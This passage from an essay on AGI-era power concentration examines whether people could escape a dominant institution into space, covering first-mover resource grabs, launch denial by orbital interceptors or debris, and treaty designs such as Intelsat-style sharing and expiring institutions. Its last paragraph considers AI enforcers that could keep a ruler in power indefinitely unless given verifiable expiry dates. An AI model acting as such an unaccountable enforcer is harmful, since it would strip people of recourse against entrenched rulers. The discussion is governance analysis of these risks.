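*AGI and Lock-in* treats space as the only place from which people who left could seriously threaten a dominant institution. Settlers beyond its reach could build a civilisation strong enough to rival it. The institution would therefore have to prevent unauthorised space travel, unless it had already sent out its own settlers and controlled everything within reach. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that if many independent groups set off in different directions, it might become permanently impossible to bring them back under one authority. Whether exit into space could last may therefore depend on whether independent groups or the institution's own settlers leave first.

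Few people could leave this way at first. At $100 per kilogram, launching one person with ten tonnes of equipment and supplies would cost $1 million. A settlement that needed regular deliveries from Earth would still depend on whoever controlled the launches.

The leader might take the best resources in space long before anyone tried to settle there. Davidson points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Suppose a country produces 90% of the world's output because its technology is far ahead. On Earth, its lead would eventually shrink as it reached the limits of what technology can do and others caught up. But if it claimed 90% of the solar system's energy and materials while it was ahead, the others would have only the remaining 10%, even if they copied all its inventions.

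This argument explains how a lead could become permanent, but not how a country would get such a lead. A country with 60% of the world's output might claim only 60% of the resources in space, especially if its rivals saw the danger. To claim more, it would need some advantage from going first.

Jordan Stone argues in *3 stages of competition for the long term future* that the first mover in space could gain a large advantage over its rivals. He imagines a country or company mining asteroids to build solar panels in orbit around the sun, then using the panels' power to mine more. He estimates that the panels would cover about 80 times their original area after four years. If the first mover had invested $500 million, a rival starting at that point would need $40 billion to catch up. The first mover might hide the project for a while by presenting it as ordinary asteroid mining, although Stone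 gives this only about a 20% chance of working.

Readers of Stone's essay raised good objections. One said that rivals with the same technology would use it within a year, so the gap would never open. Another compared today's space industry to a medieval blacksmith who wants to build a gigafactory, and said that catching up would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which nobody could keep secret. Davidson himself suspected that economic growth on Earth would settle the contest before space mattered.

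The leader could also stop others from launching. SpaceX's Starlink network already accounts for about two-thirds of all active satellites, according to Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space*. In an episode summarised in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), Parrack and Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying, and whether it could then lock its rivals out.

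A 99% share of launch capacity would not be enough for the United States to shut other countries out of space. If the rest of the world could launch 500 tonnes a year and the United States could launch 49,500, the American share would be 99%, but the others could still launch as much as before. To stop them, the United States would have to destroy their rockets or frighten them out of launching.

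Weapons that could stop people from leaving Earth may already be in development. Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence system, would put interceptors in orbit to hit missiles as they climb, and a rocket carrying settlers or solar panels climbs in much the same way. Missile defences can also shoot down satellites, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025). An interceptor in low orbit would be within reach of any one launch site for only a few minutes at a time, so the United States would need a very large number to keep some always in position.

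Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking the system, firing lasers at it from the ground or attacking American launch sites. According to the venture capital firm a16z, Russia is already jamming satellite navigation across most of eastern Europe, and China has openly considered destroying Starlink satellites. Nuclear-armed rivals might see a network that could stop their rockets as a threat to their missiles too, and attack it before it was complete. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it. That is a guess about how American governments will behave, and a later one might be less restrained.

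### Could debris block the way?

Another way to close space would be to fill low orbit with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) estimates the danger to a rocket by multiplying four quantities:

expected collisions = *n* × *σ* × *v* × *T*

Here *n* is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, *σ* is the rocket's cross-section, *v* is its speed relative to the fragments and *T* is the time it spends among them. A satellite stays in low orbit for years, but a rocket on its way out passes through in about eight minutes. At present, debris would destroy about one rocket in two million.

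The risk of collision could become much greater if satellites began to break up in a chain reaction, with fragments from each collision causing more. In a severe case that makes space 500,000 times more dangerous, a rocket would face an average of 0.25 collisions per launch. About 78% of rockets would still get through, so each successful launch would cost about 28% more.

Deliberate debris could do more harm. By the same paper's estimate, 10,000 tonnes of millimetre-sized particles would cause about 1.7 collisions per launch and let only 18% of rockets through. But this assumes that every hit destroys the rocket, and shielding can stop small particles. The debris would also spread around the planet, hit the attacker's own satellites and gradually fall back to Earth, so the attacker would have to keep replacing it. In an online discussion, *Could space debris block access to outer space*,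 the researcher behind the estimates said he now considered deliberate debris "much less of a big deal" than before. Interceptors seem more dangerous, because their owner can choose which rockets to stop.

### The cost of sealing every route

To stop everyone from leaving, a ruler would have to watch borders, bank transfers, computer networks, chip shipments and launch sites, while people trying to leave would need to find only one gap. About 5,000 people got across the Berlin Wall between 1961 and 1989, despite the guards and the minefields elsewhere on the border. Crossing completely changed their lives, though they were far too few to endanger the state.

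Businesses would also resist controls that reduce their sales. But AI would make surveillance much cheaper, and the systems doing it would not take bribes or ignore violations. If a dominant institution could afford to have an AI watch every person, it could probably afford to close most exit routes too.

The ruler might not bother to stop people from leaving, because most departures would not threaten it. A family that moves to another country or a religious community that wants a valley to itself is not going to build a rival power. If the ruler thinks this way, the routes most likely to stay open are the ones least likely to change anything for those left behind, though those routes would still be worth protecting.

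### Agreements to keep exit open

Current law offers some protection in space. Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* explains that no country may claim or control outer space. But the Outer Space Treaty does not make clear how much a private company may take from an asteroid, and American policy is permissive. Under the Artemis Accords, a set of principles led by the United States, countries can declare "safety zones" around their operations. A Georgia Tech article reports the worry that such arrangements could become territorial claims in practice.

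MacAskill wants governments to delay large-scale space mining and settlement. They could ban some uses of space resources or require international approval for them. These rules might take effect only under certain conditions, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. He also suggests that new laws or treaties include a clause requiring international agreement for travel beyond the solar system or claims to resources there. According to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, agreement is most feasible on questions like this because they aren't urgent.

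Such a clause could stop one country from taking everything, but it would also require a persecuted group to get permission to leave. If permission had to be unanimous, any government could veto a departure. Limiting how much anyone may claim would protect exit better than limiting who may travel.

MacAskill also proposes making new institutions explicitly temporary, so that they end unless their members renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to expire after 19 years, because he thought one generation had no right to bind the next. The modern precedent is Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began in 1964 under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and these took effect in 1973. MacAskill says the temporary start helped to persuade other countries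 to join.

The United States gave up a good deal of its voting power in Intelsat. Its company Comsat began with about 61% of the votes, but the permanent agreements capped any member's share at 40%. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* therefore treats Intelsat as proof that countries can share a project of great commercial and strategic importance.

But the United States needed its partners, because a satellite link across the Atlantic is useless without a ground station and a telephone company at the other end. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would need others much less.

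The United States also used its control of launches to protect Intelsat from competition. In the early 1970s France and West Germany needed an American rocket for their Symphonie communications satellites, and the United States agreed to launch them only if they were not used commercially. European governments responded by building their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. They no longer had to rely on American rockets, but getting there took years, and a leader in AI might use such a delay to get too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

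A shared AI project could also close off exit. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a project that would have a monopoly on developing AGI, by law or in practice, and would make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. If the project failed to prevent a dictatorship, nobody would have a rival AI to turn to. One reader of the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that it would be hard to keep a multinational project's technology from spreading. That spread would help people who might need to escape the project, but it would also make dangerous AI harder to control.

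All these agreements need someone to enforce them against the strongest party. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, after giving the required six months' notice. Russia called this a mistake but could not prevent it. Other governments could see large space launches, so they would probably know if a leader broke its promises in space. That would help only if they could still respond, for instance by refusing to supply chipmaking machines.

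An expiry date has the same weakness. Soldiers and officials can stop obeying a ruler who stays on after his term ends, but AI enforcers might obey him for ever. Developers could also design them to stop when the term ends. MacAskill suggests that a law could expire after a set amount of computation as well as after a number of years, and *AGI and Lock-in* allows for institutions whose values specify when they end. If the AI enforcers had a built-in expiry date, removing the ruler would not require an outside power. But other countries would have to inspect the system before it took control, and they would need a reliable way to tell whether the expiry date was real.
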